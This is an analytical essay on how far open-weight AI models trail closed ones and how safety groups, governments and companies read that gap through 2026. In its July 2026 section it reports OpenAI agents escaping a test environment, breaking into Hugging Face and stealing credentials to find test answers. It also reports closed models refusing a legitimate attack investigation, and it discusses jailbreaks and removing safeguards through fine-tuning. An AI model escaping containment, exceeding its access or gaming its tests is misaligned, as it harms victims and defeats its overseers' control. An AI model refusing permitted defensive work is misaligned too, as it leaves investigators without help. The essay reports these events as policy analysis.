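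The timing suggests GLM-5.3 contributed, since its weights came out at the end of August. But the NCSC did not single it out, and the resellers it mentions sell API access, which can include closed models. Cheap open-weight models had also been available for months, including V4-Pro, which cost $1.19 for a long attack. Some of the rise may come from better tools for running the models. Open weights probably made these attacks cheaper and harder to shut down, but the NCSC's account doesn't show how many would have happened without open weights.

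The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new, and that basic good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its examples of what AI can now find in minutes include a forgotten password key and an unprotected connection to a company's systems. Project Glasswing searched for unknown flaws in important software, so it could not have removed weaknesses like these. A longer lag might not have helped much either, because organisations had already tolerated many of them for years. Such neglect is now more dangerous because attackers search faster and more thoroughly than before.

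The damage so far is less than some people expected when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Lambert argued in the early autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, that little had changed in the month after its release, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. He revisited the argument after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October. He largely stands by it but is nervous about it, and he concedes that "fine" understates the turbulence for anyone who wasn't already expecting some.

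The release of GLM-5.3 in August is imperfect evidence for what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April, because by the time criminals could download GLM-5.3, defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. If that work is why the harm was modest, the lag was useful, and the April release would have been worse.

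## Which safety organisations relied on the lag between 2023 and 2025?

Very few safety organisations wrote that the lag made open release acceptable. Individuals, a US government agency and Epoch AI came closest to saying so. Among the safety organisations that mentioned the lag, one cited it to warn that dangerous models would soon be free to download, and another mentioned it only when pointing out that open models were improving fast.

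### What relying on the lag looks like

*Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the argument most plainly. Its author wanted open models to trail the frontier by "a year or two" so that the world could evaluate and prepare for big risks, and thought they already did. If open models looked likely to catch up, the author would support a compulsory delay. Developers would first let people use a new model for defence, perhaps through an API, and publish the weights later. Security researchers similarly tell a software maker about a flaw before announcing it.

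The post states how long the lag is, how the time could be used, and when the author would want a new rule. The author mainly feared misuse on a huge scale, such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions of people. They were less worried about a rogue open model spreading itself across the internet, because they didn't expect it to gain much power that way. This was one person's view, and none of the organisations discussed below set out the whole argument.

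### Seger and others in 2023

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. Elizabeth Seger led the paper, with co-authors from more than a dozen other institutions. The co-authors noted that signing it did not mean they or their employers endorsed every claim.

Seger and her co-authors argued that some models likely to arrive soon would be too risky to open-source, "at least initially". Such models might become safe to release later, once society was more resilient and safety methods had improved. Like those who relied on the lag, they saw value in delay. But they wanted developers and governments to create the delay on purpose and end it when defences were good enough, rather than assuming that open developers would stay a certain number of months behind.

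A footnote explains why the paper uses the term "highly capable" models instead of "frontier" ones. The frontier keeps moving, so a model that can do serious harm may soon be behind it, and the term was meant to keep developers careful with such a model anyway. Someone who relied on the lag could have accepted the same facts and been reassured that a closed model had reached the same capability first.

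Seger and her co-authors also expected abilities to spread as costs fell. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 a developer could in theory have trained an equally powerful model for $450,000. They thought a few rich companies would still make nearly all the advances at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues described the same pattern of leaders and followers in 2023, but Seger and her co-authors concluded from it that developers should assess the risks thoroughly before every open release.

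Their doubts about defence help to explain the difference. When someone publishes a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually fix it completely and send the fix out automatically. Drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, the paper tentatively concludes that openness will help attackers more in the case of advanced AI. Researchers may struggle to find the source of a problem inside a model, their fixes are often partial, and some harms can be reduced only by changing social systems. If that is right, a few months of warning would help defenders less than it might seem.

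The paper describes how a developer can create its own lag. In a staged release, the company offers progressively larger versions of a model through an API and watches how people misuse each one before releasing the next. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, it has learned that it should not publish the weights, because users could remove those safeguards. But competitors can take its customers while it waits, unless regulators make every developer do the same.

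### Four replies to NTIA

In February 2024, on President Biden's orders, the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked the public about open weights. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) includes a question about whether anyone could estimate the time between a closed model and an open one of similar performance, and how that time would change. An organisation that tolerated open release because of this lag had an obvious chance to say so in response.

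The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which works on the danger of losing control of AI smarter than people, estimated the lag. MIRI (2024) compared GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model of about the same ability from December 2023. Based on this 21-month difference, it wrote that "at least naively" open models might be about two years behind, and concluded that the public might be able to download the equivalent of 2024's closed models by early 2026.

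MIRI offered this as evidence that powerful weights would spread, and did not treat the two years as a reason to relax. It thought existing models were safe enough only because they were not very capable, and it wanted developers to release weights only when confident that this would cause no significant harm. It also pointed out that people keep finding ways to make a model more capable after its release, through better prompts, added tools or further training. A model that passed every test at release could therefore become dangerous later, when nobody could withdraw it.

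MIRI's estimate was far too long. On Epoch's index, an open-weight model tied with GPT-4 in May 2024, two months after MIRI wrote. Part of the error came from the starting date. Most people first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, and counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 gives a lag of about a year. The error doesn't weaken MIRI's position, because a shorter lag made its warning more urgent. But anyone who had used the same figure to plan two years of defensive work would have had less time than they expected.

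The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) mentions the lag in half a sentence. It says that open language models had been behind the frontier but had advanced rapidly in recent months, and that Meta was planning to spend billions of dollars on models that would eventually lead the industry. The center urged the government to plan ahead for open models that could help people make biological weapons.

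A biosecurity group might find little reassurance in the lag. Many of the best AI tools for designing proteins and DNA were already fully open, so the group could not learn of their risks from closed models first. The developers of one such tool, Evo, had excluded viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. Within a month of its release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. In another case, researchers spent $200 on computing to remove the safeguards that kept a Llama 2 model from answering questions about virology.

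The center accepted that the evidence of harm was thin. Small studies had found no statistically significant advantage for people planning a biological attack with a language model over people using a search engine. In OpenAI's study, however, the experts with GPT-4 were more accurate on all five measures. The center asked for narrow rules aimed at the creation or revival of viruses that could start a pandemic, and suggested that the government consider future export controls on models with such abilities.

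Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommends that the government get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second recommendation depends on a model's risk, regardless of how far the model is behind the frontier.

The Center for a New American Security, a security think tank, gave the fullest answer to NTIA's question about the lag. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) expected that open models might fall further behind. Training a leading model would soon cost more than $1 billion, and a company that gave its weights away would struggle to earn that back. Leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, and good training data was getting scarce. Closed companies had also started to sell cheap, fast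 models, which made open ones less attractive. The French company Mistral had already withheld the weights of its newest large model, after publishing those of earlier flagships.

These were sensible reasons, but within a year DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, with a lag of about four months. Withers had seen Chinese developers mainly as beneficiaries of American weights. He thought that while the United States led, it might encourage the spread of models close to or slightly ahead of China's best and discourage open release of the most advanced American ones. This policy depends on the gap between the two countries rather than the gap between open and closed models. By 2026 most of the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so American restraint alone could no longer keep the strongest weights from being published.

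Supporters of openness did not rely on the lag either. In a submission to NTIA, Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute and not a safety group, asked the agency to judge open models by their marginal risk.

### NTIA's "policymaking runway"

NTIA received 332 comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024. The report finds too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to conclude that restrictions would never be right. The agency considered restricting weights and actively promoting openness, but chose to monitor developments and prepare to act.

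NTIA's *Recommendations* calls the lag the "policymaking runway" and includes it among the things the government should watch. It says the government should test closed models to learn what open ones would soon be able to do. For each risk, the government should choose warning signs, decide in advance what level would be worrying, and list possible responses, such as licensing models before release or letting the public use a model only through a hosted service. NTIA noted that restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open-weight model.

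NTIA tolerated open release because it saw too little evidence of marginal risk, and it relied on the lag to give it time to reconsider. If the lag shrank, officials would have to act faster, but that would not in itself be a reason for a ban. NTIA did not say how short a lag would be too short.

Biden ordered the consultation on 30 October 2023, and NTIA took nine months to produce recommendations, before anyone had written a rule. A one-year lag would allow for that work with three months left over, but a four-month lag would be too short unless officials had agreed beforehand what they would do. NTIA proposed this kind of advance planning but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

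### SB 1047 and the models it would have spared

California's legislature was meanwhile debating SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The final version covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers who adapted an existing covered model had the same duties only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

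A limit on computing spares many models that are some way behind the frontier, because followers can use better algorithms. MIRI told NTIA that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If a closed model used *C* operations, a follower could match it with exactly 10^26 after this many months:

lag = 8 × log₂(*C* / 10^26)

| Operations used to train the closed model | Lag after which a follower could match it at the threshold |
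|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.7 months |
| 2 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 4 × 10^26 | 16 months |
| 10 × 10^26 | 27 months |

The bill would therefore have worked a little like a rule based on the lag. It would have covered an open developer four months behind a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but not one a year behind, provided both developers used computing as efficiently as MIRI's figure implies. In practice, some followers needed much less computing. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, well under half the threshold.

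Supporters of the bill did not generally defend the thresholds in this way. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, presented them as protection for start-ups, university researchers and small developers, who could not afford to train a model above the thresholds and would therefore avoid the paperwork. That argument concerns who should bear the burden of regulation, and it would hold equally well if open models were five years behind the frontier or level with it.

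An earlier version of SB 1047 would have exempted fewer developers behind the frontier, because it also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however little computing it used. Legislators dropped this clause and added the $100 million condition. MIRI had warned NTIA about the same weakness in Biden's executive order, which used 10^26 operations as a threshold for reporting. MIRI thought the threshold was adequate for the time being, but wanted regulators to have the power to lower it quickly as algorithms improved. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the bill's computing threshold, starting in 2027.

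The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, co-sponsored the bill. So at least one prominent safety organisation backed a law that did not restrict models behind the frontier, without basing its argument on the lag. The Future of Life Institute had taken a similar position in March 2023, when its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Open models were then well below that level, but the limit would have applied to any open developer who reached it.

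Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the expensive ones, so a law covering only the largest models might give people a false sense of security. Models that trail the frontier pose the same problem if their training falls below the bill's threshold.

### "A window for policymakers"

Epoch published its one-year estimate of the lag five weeks after the veto. Time quoted Epoch's researchers as saying that the lag gave policymakers and AI companies "a window" in which to assess frontier abilities before open models acquired them. This is the early-warning argument. Their claim covers only assessing an ability, which takes less time than building a defence against it, and they did not say that a year was enough for either.

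The article also said the lag might not last. The upcoming Llama 4 could narrow the gap further if Meta released it openly. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had written in July that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry.

Seger, who had moved to the think tank Demos, told Time that if the gap kept widening, people concerned with frontier safety would not have to "worry so much about open ecosystems", since anything new would happen first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, she said, they would need to think much harder about whether, how and when to regulate open models.

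This is the clearest statement from the period that policy should depend on the trend, and it is in tension with the footnote in her 2023 paper. The two can be reconciled if regulators use the gap to decide where to look first and a model's abilities to decide whether it is safe to release. But a widening gap would only postpone the problem. Open models that fall from one year behind to two would still eventually reach each dangerous ability, so someone would need to use those two years to prepare.

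### After DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after the first version of o1. On the same day, Donald Trump took office and revoked the executive order that had led to NTIA's report.

R1 also showed how little protection a computing threshold might have given. DeepSeek built it on its V3 model, which by the company's account uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token:

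6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Training V3 took about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. The later training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use nearly thirty times as much computing as V3 itself to bring the total to that threshold.

According to the forum post, a lag of a year or two had made open release tolerable. Four months was far shorter, so R1 came close to meeting the post's condition for a compulsory delay. The organisations that replied to NTIA had not tied their positions to a lag of any particular length, so R1 did not require them to revise anything.

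The best-known reactions from people concerned with safety were about export controls and competition between developers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, and used this to argue for stricter controls on exporting chips to China. He made no proposal about open weights. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that a closer race was usually bad for safety, because a company that is well ahead has room to be careful and one with a close rival may not. In his argument, a lead matters for the time it gives developers rather than defenders.

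Helen Toner made the fullest use of the lag of anyone in AI policy during these years, in her April 2025 case for adaptation buffers. She wrote it after R1, so a short lag had not deterred her, but she was writing in a personal capacity. She was responding to a March paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors, who wanted model weights kept secure.

Meanwhile, official policy moved towards openness. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorsed open-weight models in July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August.

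### How common was the argument?

| Organisation | Date | Lag assumed | Use made of the lag | Position on open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (Seger and others) | 2023 | None | Warned that models behind the frontier could still be dangerous | Hold back some models, at least initially |
| MIRI | 27 March 2024 | About two years | Evidence that powerful weights would spread | Release only if confident of no significant harm |
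| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 27 March 2024 | No figure | Mentioned in passing | Plan ahead; consider narrow export controls |
| Center for AI Policy | 29 March 2024 | None | None in its main recommendations | Keep high-risk weights from spreading |
| Center for a New American Security (Withers) | 4 April 2024 | No figure; might grow | Forecast for NTIA | Discourage release of the most advanced US models |
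| NTIA | 30 July 2024 | No figure; should be monitored | Time for the government to respond | No restrictions yet |
| Epoch AI | November 2024 | About one year | Time to assess new abilities | None reported by Time |

Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes AI safety groups as quietly neutral on open weights. MIRI and the Center for AI Policy are exceptions, since both told the government in 2024 that some weights should stay private. Alexander acknowledges that a few groups have proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but he says they regard this as an unwanted side effect. He knew of no group that had made opposing open weights the centre of its work.

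Neutrality is hard to interpret. A group may have said nothing because it thought the lag made open release safe enough for now, because it saw benefits in openness, or because it didn't want to use its influence on a fight it expected to lose, which is one of Alexander's reasons. Organisations content with the status quo also have less reason to write to a government agency, so the argument from the lag may have been more common in conversation than in print. The four safety and security groups in the table that replied to NTIA are a tiny share of its 332 commenters. Their replies show that safety groups could discuss the lag without being reassured by it, but not how many people were privately reassured.

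## How did each side interpret a small or shrinking gap?

By 2026, most people in the debate accepted that open-weight models were only months behind closed ones, but they drew different conclusions. Some safety researchers thought this left less time to prepare, and called for urgent work on testing and safeguards. Supporters of openness thought restrictions were futile or harmful, and wanted defenders to have models as good as the attackers'. Some people who worried about concentrated power valued open models as a check on the leading companies, while others in the debate cared mainly about which country was ahead. People argued over these views publicly after Kimi K3 was announced.

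### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and said it rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the news rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

On the same day, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in at the company. AI agents had hidden an attack in a dataset, used it to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and spent a weekend collecting login details and moving through internal systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), they had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the tests OpenAI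 was giving them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they opposed a prohibition. They wrote that defenders need models "with comparable capabilities" to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique, the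 only part of the letter that Willison (2026) found surprising in *Open letters about AI development*.

The signatories grew from 35 companies to more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although both mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed, as did Hugging Face and Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, but Anthropic did not. On Monday 27 July, Nvidia followed up with the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

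Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic that day, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. US officials were reportedly considering barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei thought this would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

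Amodei proposed controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, and would apply before release to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones, but he wanted tests to establish whether they were in practice and whether developers could reduce the risk. He pointed to research on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio as one promising way to reduce it. He thought testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree because biological weapons made with AI threaten China too.

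Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputed what he took to be two other claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defences would take years.

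The signatories were more cautious than Amodei's summary suggests. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they never compared how much it helps defenders with how much it helps attackers. Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails his proposed tests. A closed model's developer could add filters and try again, but an open-weight model's developer might have to keep the weights private. Mandatory testing could therefore prevent some open releases even without a ban.

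### Less time to prepare

In August, the safety organisation SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, but much further behind on safeguards. In its tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said the most capable models are not necessarily the riskiest.

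The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 is incomplete because the benchmark was unfinished, but government tests support the same conclusion. AISI put the lag in hacking at only a few months, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The safeguards may resist manipulative prompts better than those of other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI notes that people who run the model themselves can bypass them.

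Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2, the weaker model, is more alarming because criminals can run it privately and manage teams of hacking agents that break into a victim's network, stay there and spread. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview do nothing to prevent that.

Around the end of 2025, Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, called for more urgency. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, he told other safety researchers that open-weight models were just a few months behind closed ones. A year earlier, he recalled, people who discussed frontier AI usually meant a few closed models. The field had developed its safety frameworks for those models, and some of its methods depend on a developer being able to monitor users. Casper wanted more research on safeguards that still work after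 someone downloads the weights.

Casper said that research had a long way to go. The best defences that developers add after the main training can usually survive a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works much better. The biosecurity explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* describes an experiment Casper worked on, using models with 6.9 billion weights. After further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, the filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than unfiltered ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

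The explainer, written for people in policy, puts the lag at roughly three months and narrowing. It calls for more funding for safety research on the early stages of training, and for serious discussion of when developers should publish weights. Epoch's estimates don't show the lag narrowing, but neither recommendation depends on that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also cites a rapidly closing gap as a reason to make openness depend on demonstrated safety.

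A longer lag between closed and open models would do little to prevent some harms, because they don't require models near the frontier. Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders favour open models for generating images of child sexual abuse because they can use them offline, where nobody moderates the results.

One reply to calls for urgency is that the predicted disaster hasn't happened. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as Mythos Preview's 56. Yet by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Lambert had found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

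A month is a short time, and attribution is difficult. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of its attacker's actions, but when it first reported the attack, it could not tell which model had carried them out, or even whether the model was open or closed. Investigators will often have less evidence about a criminal who runs a model on private machines. The lack of attributed attacks is therefore better evidence against an immediate catastrophe than against a gradual rise in ordinary crime, which British officials reported that autumn.

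Closed models are also easier to misuse than SaferAI's result for Opus suggests. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI discovered hundreds of them when it examined two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI. But a company can fix its closed model once it learns of a jailbreak. Separate safety tools don't give open-weight models the same protection. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight model that screens text and images. It can help a business block harmful requests, but it doesn't help when the attacker is the one running the model.

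### Equal tools for defenders

People argued against restricting open models before the gap looked so small. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, partly because it was behind the frontier, and two days later released the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model. Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep future ones closed. According to *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, an unspoken consensus was forming among American companies to release model weights only for models that trail the best.

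The AI Frontiers writer thought this consensus would lead to "digital feudalism", with workers, small businesses and public agencies renting essential AI from a handful of companies, though people who relied on the lag could have welcomed it. Developers had already published more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen. Keeping such models permanently behind the frontier would deny the best AI to everyone who builds on them.

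The writer conceded that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw, but argued that others besides developers can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, security firms can fix software flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA can control what they sell. The writer would therefore restrict a model only if there were good evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce in a way with fewer drawbacks.

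The AI Frontiers article's evidence is now out of date. In 2025, its writer could claim that even the best models gave attackers only a negligible advantage. Within a year, Mythos Preview was writing exploits by itself and GLM-5.3's weights were public. Lambert, who opposes restrictions, admitted in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026) that an open model at Mythos's level was a harder case than earlier scares, because the danger to computer systems was real and present. By the AI Frontiers writer's own standard, the case for restricting a model with strong hacking skills is better than in 2025.

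The AI Frontiers writer was also willing to require outside evaluations before release, with the results shared with a body such as CAISI or AISI, and a documented decision about known and foreseeable risks. Amodei proposed something similar a year later. They differ mainly on what to do when the evidence is uncertain. The writer would permit release, while Amodei would not assume in advance that broad access favours defenders.

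Others thought restriction had come too late. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands. No one can do that for abilities in weights that people have already downloaded, but delaying the next, more capable model could still help, because defenders could use the extra months.

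The break-in at Hugging Face became the main example for people who think restrictions hurt defenders. To analyse the attack, the company had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the closed models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. The attacker's data, including the login details in it, stayed on the company's systems.

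According to Hugging Face, a monitoring system that used an unnamed AI model first raised the alarm, and GLM-5.2 then reconstructed what the intruders had done. Some accounts give GLM-5.2 too much credit, such as *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026). Hugging Face needed a model that would do the work, and GLM-5.2 did it despite being weaker than the OpenAI models behind the attack, one of which was not public. The incident therefore doesn't support the letter's claim that defenders need comparable capabilities, though it does show that an over-cautious safeguard can delay a legitimate investigation.

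A closed developer could fix that problem by approving defenders in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Registration doesn't help a victim who hasn't applied before an attack, and even registered defenders must send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but said its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

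Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made larger claims about the value of open models for defence. Papadatos, who was thinking of hospitals, disagreed and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Security firms and AI companies can turn a new open model into a defence within hours, while a hospital has to wait for someone else to build a product and then has to install it.

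The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also argued, when it announced GLM-5.3, that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools that a few closed companies would otherwise control. Even Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, who called GLM-5.3's safeguards lax, accepted that its abilities could help defenders. The disagreement is over whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer probably differs by field. Hugging Face's experience is a poor guide to biology because vaccines take so much longer than software fixes.

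### A check on the leading companies

Some safety researchers value open models because these models spread power. In the talk where he urged more work on safeguards, Casper said that open-weight models diffuse power and influence, and that this might be necessary for any good future with AI. By October 2026, according to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on holding back some highly capable models, considered the spread of power the clearest argument for open models. Neither claimed that a gap of a few months is small enough for open models to spread power in this way.

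A small gap does limit what companies can charge. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in August with the cost of each task in the test:

| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 63 | $2.34 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 61 | $0.84 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open, released two weeks later | 60 | $0.68 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 60 | $0.84 |
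| GLM-5.2 | Open | 53 | $0.44 |

A customer willing to give up three points could replace Opus 5 with GLM-5.3 at less than a third of the cost. But Grok 4.6 offered a similar saving, so competition between closed companies limits prices too. Unlike any closed model, open weights also assure the customer that a supplier can't cut off access.

Open-weight models that arrive later do less to limit the power that comes from having an ability first. Anthropic alone decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview, and an open-weight model with similar hacking ability took nearly five months to appear. Anthropic used its position to help defenders, but a less scrupulous company, or a government that took control of one, could have used the model for attacks.

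*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, by Asawa and Gonzalez, argued in June 2026 that weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave power with those who already hold it, while open models at the frontier would be too dangerous for the government to accept. It added that few people outside the leading companies understand how those companies build their best models, and that regulators have to rely on advice from the firms they regulate. Weights alone don't supply this knowledge. Asawa and Gonzalez want public-interest institutions with enough money and computing power to do frontier research themselves, and secure ways for independent researchers to study closed models without publishing the weights. They offer this as a sketch, and acknowledge that the cost of frontier research pushed earlier non-profit efforts into commercial structures.

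Other critics of concentrated power focus on the controls. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could leave AI in the hands of a few companies and US agencies, and divert money from repairing vulnerable systems. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026), Scott is sceptical of both the industry's supporters of openness and its advocates of caution.

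Companies that release open models can also stop doing so. The AI Frontiers writer thinks openness at the frontier would spread power, but accepts that only firms with other income may be able to give such expensive models away, and perhaps only for a time. A small gap in 2026 is therefore weak protection against a company that gains a large lead in 2028, if the companies behind it have stopped releasing open models by then.

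### A contest between states

Amodei was mainly concerned about the gap between the United States and authoritarian governments. He feared that such a government would build more powerful AI and use it to gain lasting military superiority or repress its own people. He wrote that this danger doesn't depend on whether that government's companies publish their weights, because the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for China's army and security ministry.

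On this view, the open-closed lag is useful mainly as a rough sign of how close China is to the United States, since Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. But if China had a secret model better than its published ones, the lag would make the American lead look longer than it was. And if the lag shrank because an American company published a better open-weight model, that would not show whether China had caught up at all.

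Amodei thought distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, gave Chinese developers more credit. According to Lawfare, he wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

The signatories of the July letter also wanted the United States to lead, but they wrote that the country would be judged by whether its open models spread into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. China could trail on every benchmark and still win by that standard if most of the world built its products on Chinese weights. Amodei fears military superiority, and for that the most capable model matters most, even if only one government can use it.

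Wei rejects treating the problem as a contest. Wei argues that closed models aren't inherently safer and that countries should cooperate because AI is advancing faster than the rules for it. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, against American ones is a striking example, but it didn't require governments to cooperate because anyone could download the model. Wei's argument for cooperation applies better to safety testing. Despite his concern about China, Amodei also concluded that safety tests would have to include China.

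### Commercial interests

Axios suggests that a company's business model can help predict its position on open weights. Nvidia makes money selling chips, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Cheap open models threatened OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits just as both companies were preparing to go public.

OpenAI only partly fits this pattern. It signed the July letter, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. The two positions are compatible, because the letter acknowledged real risks. But OpenAI gave up little by signing it while keeping its best models closed. Anthropic's position also partly serves its interests. It opposed a ban that would have protected it from Chinese competition, but action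 against distillation would make its models harder to copy.

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accuses all sides of keeping the debate shallow to serve their own interests. Asawa and Gonzalez are more forgiving of the closed companies. They think these companies may be sincere about safety, and that they know the most about what their models can do. But warnings from these companies can help justify rules that limit competition, so Asawa and Gonzalez would not accept the companies' policy recommendations without scrutiny.

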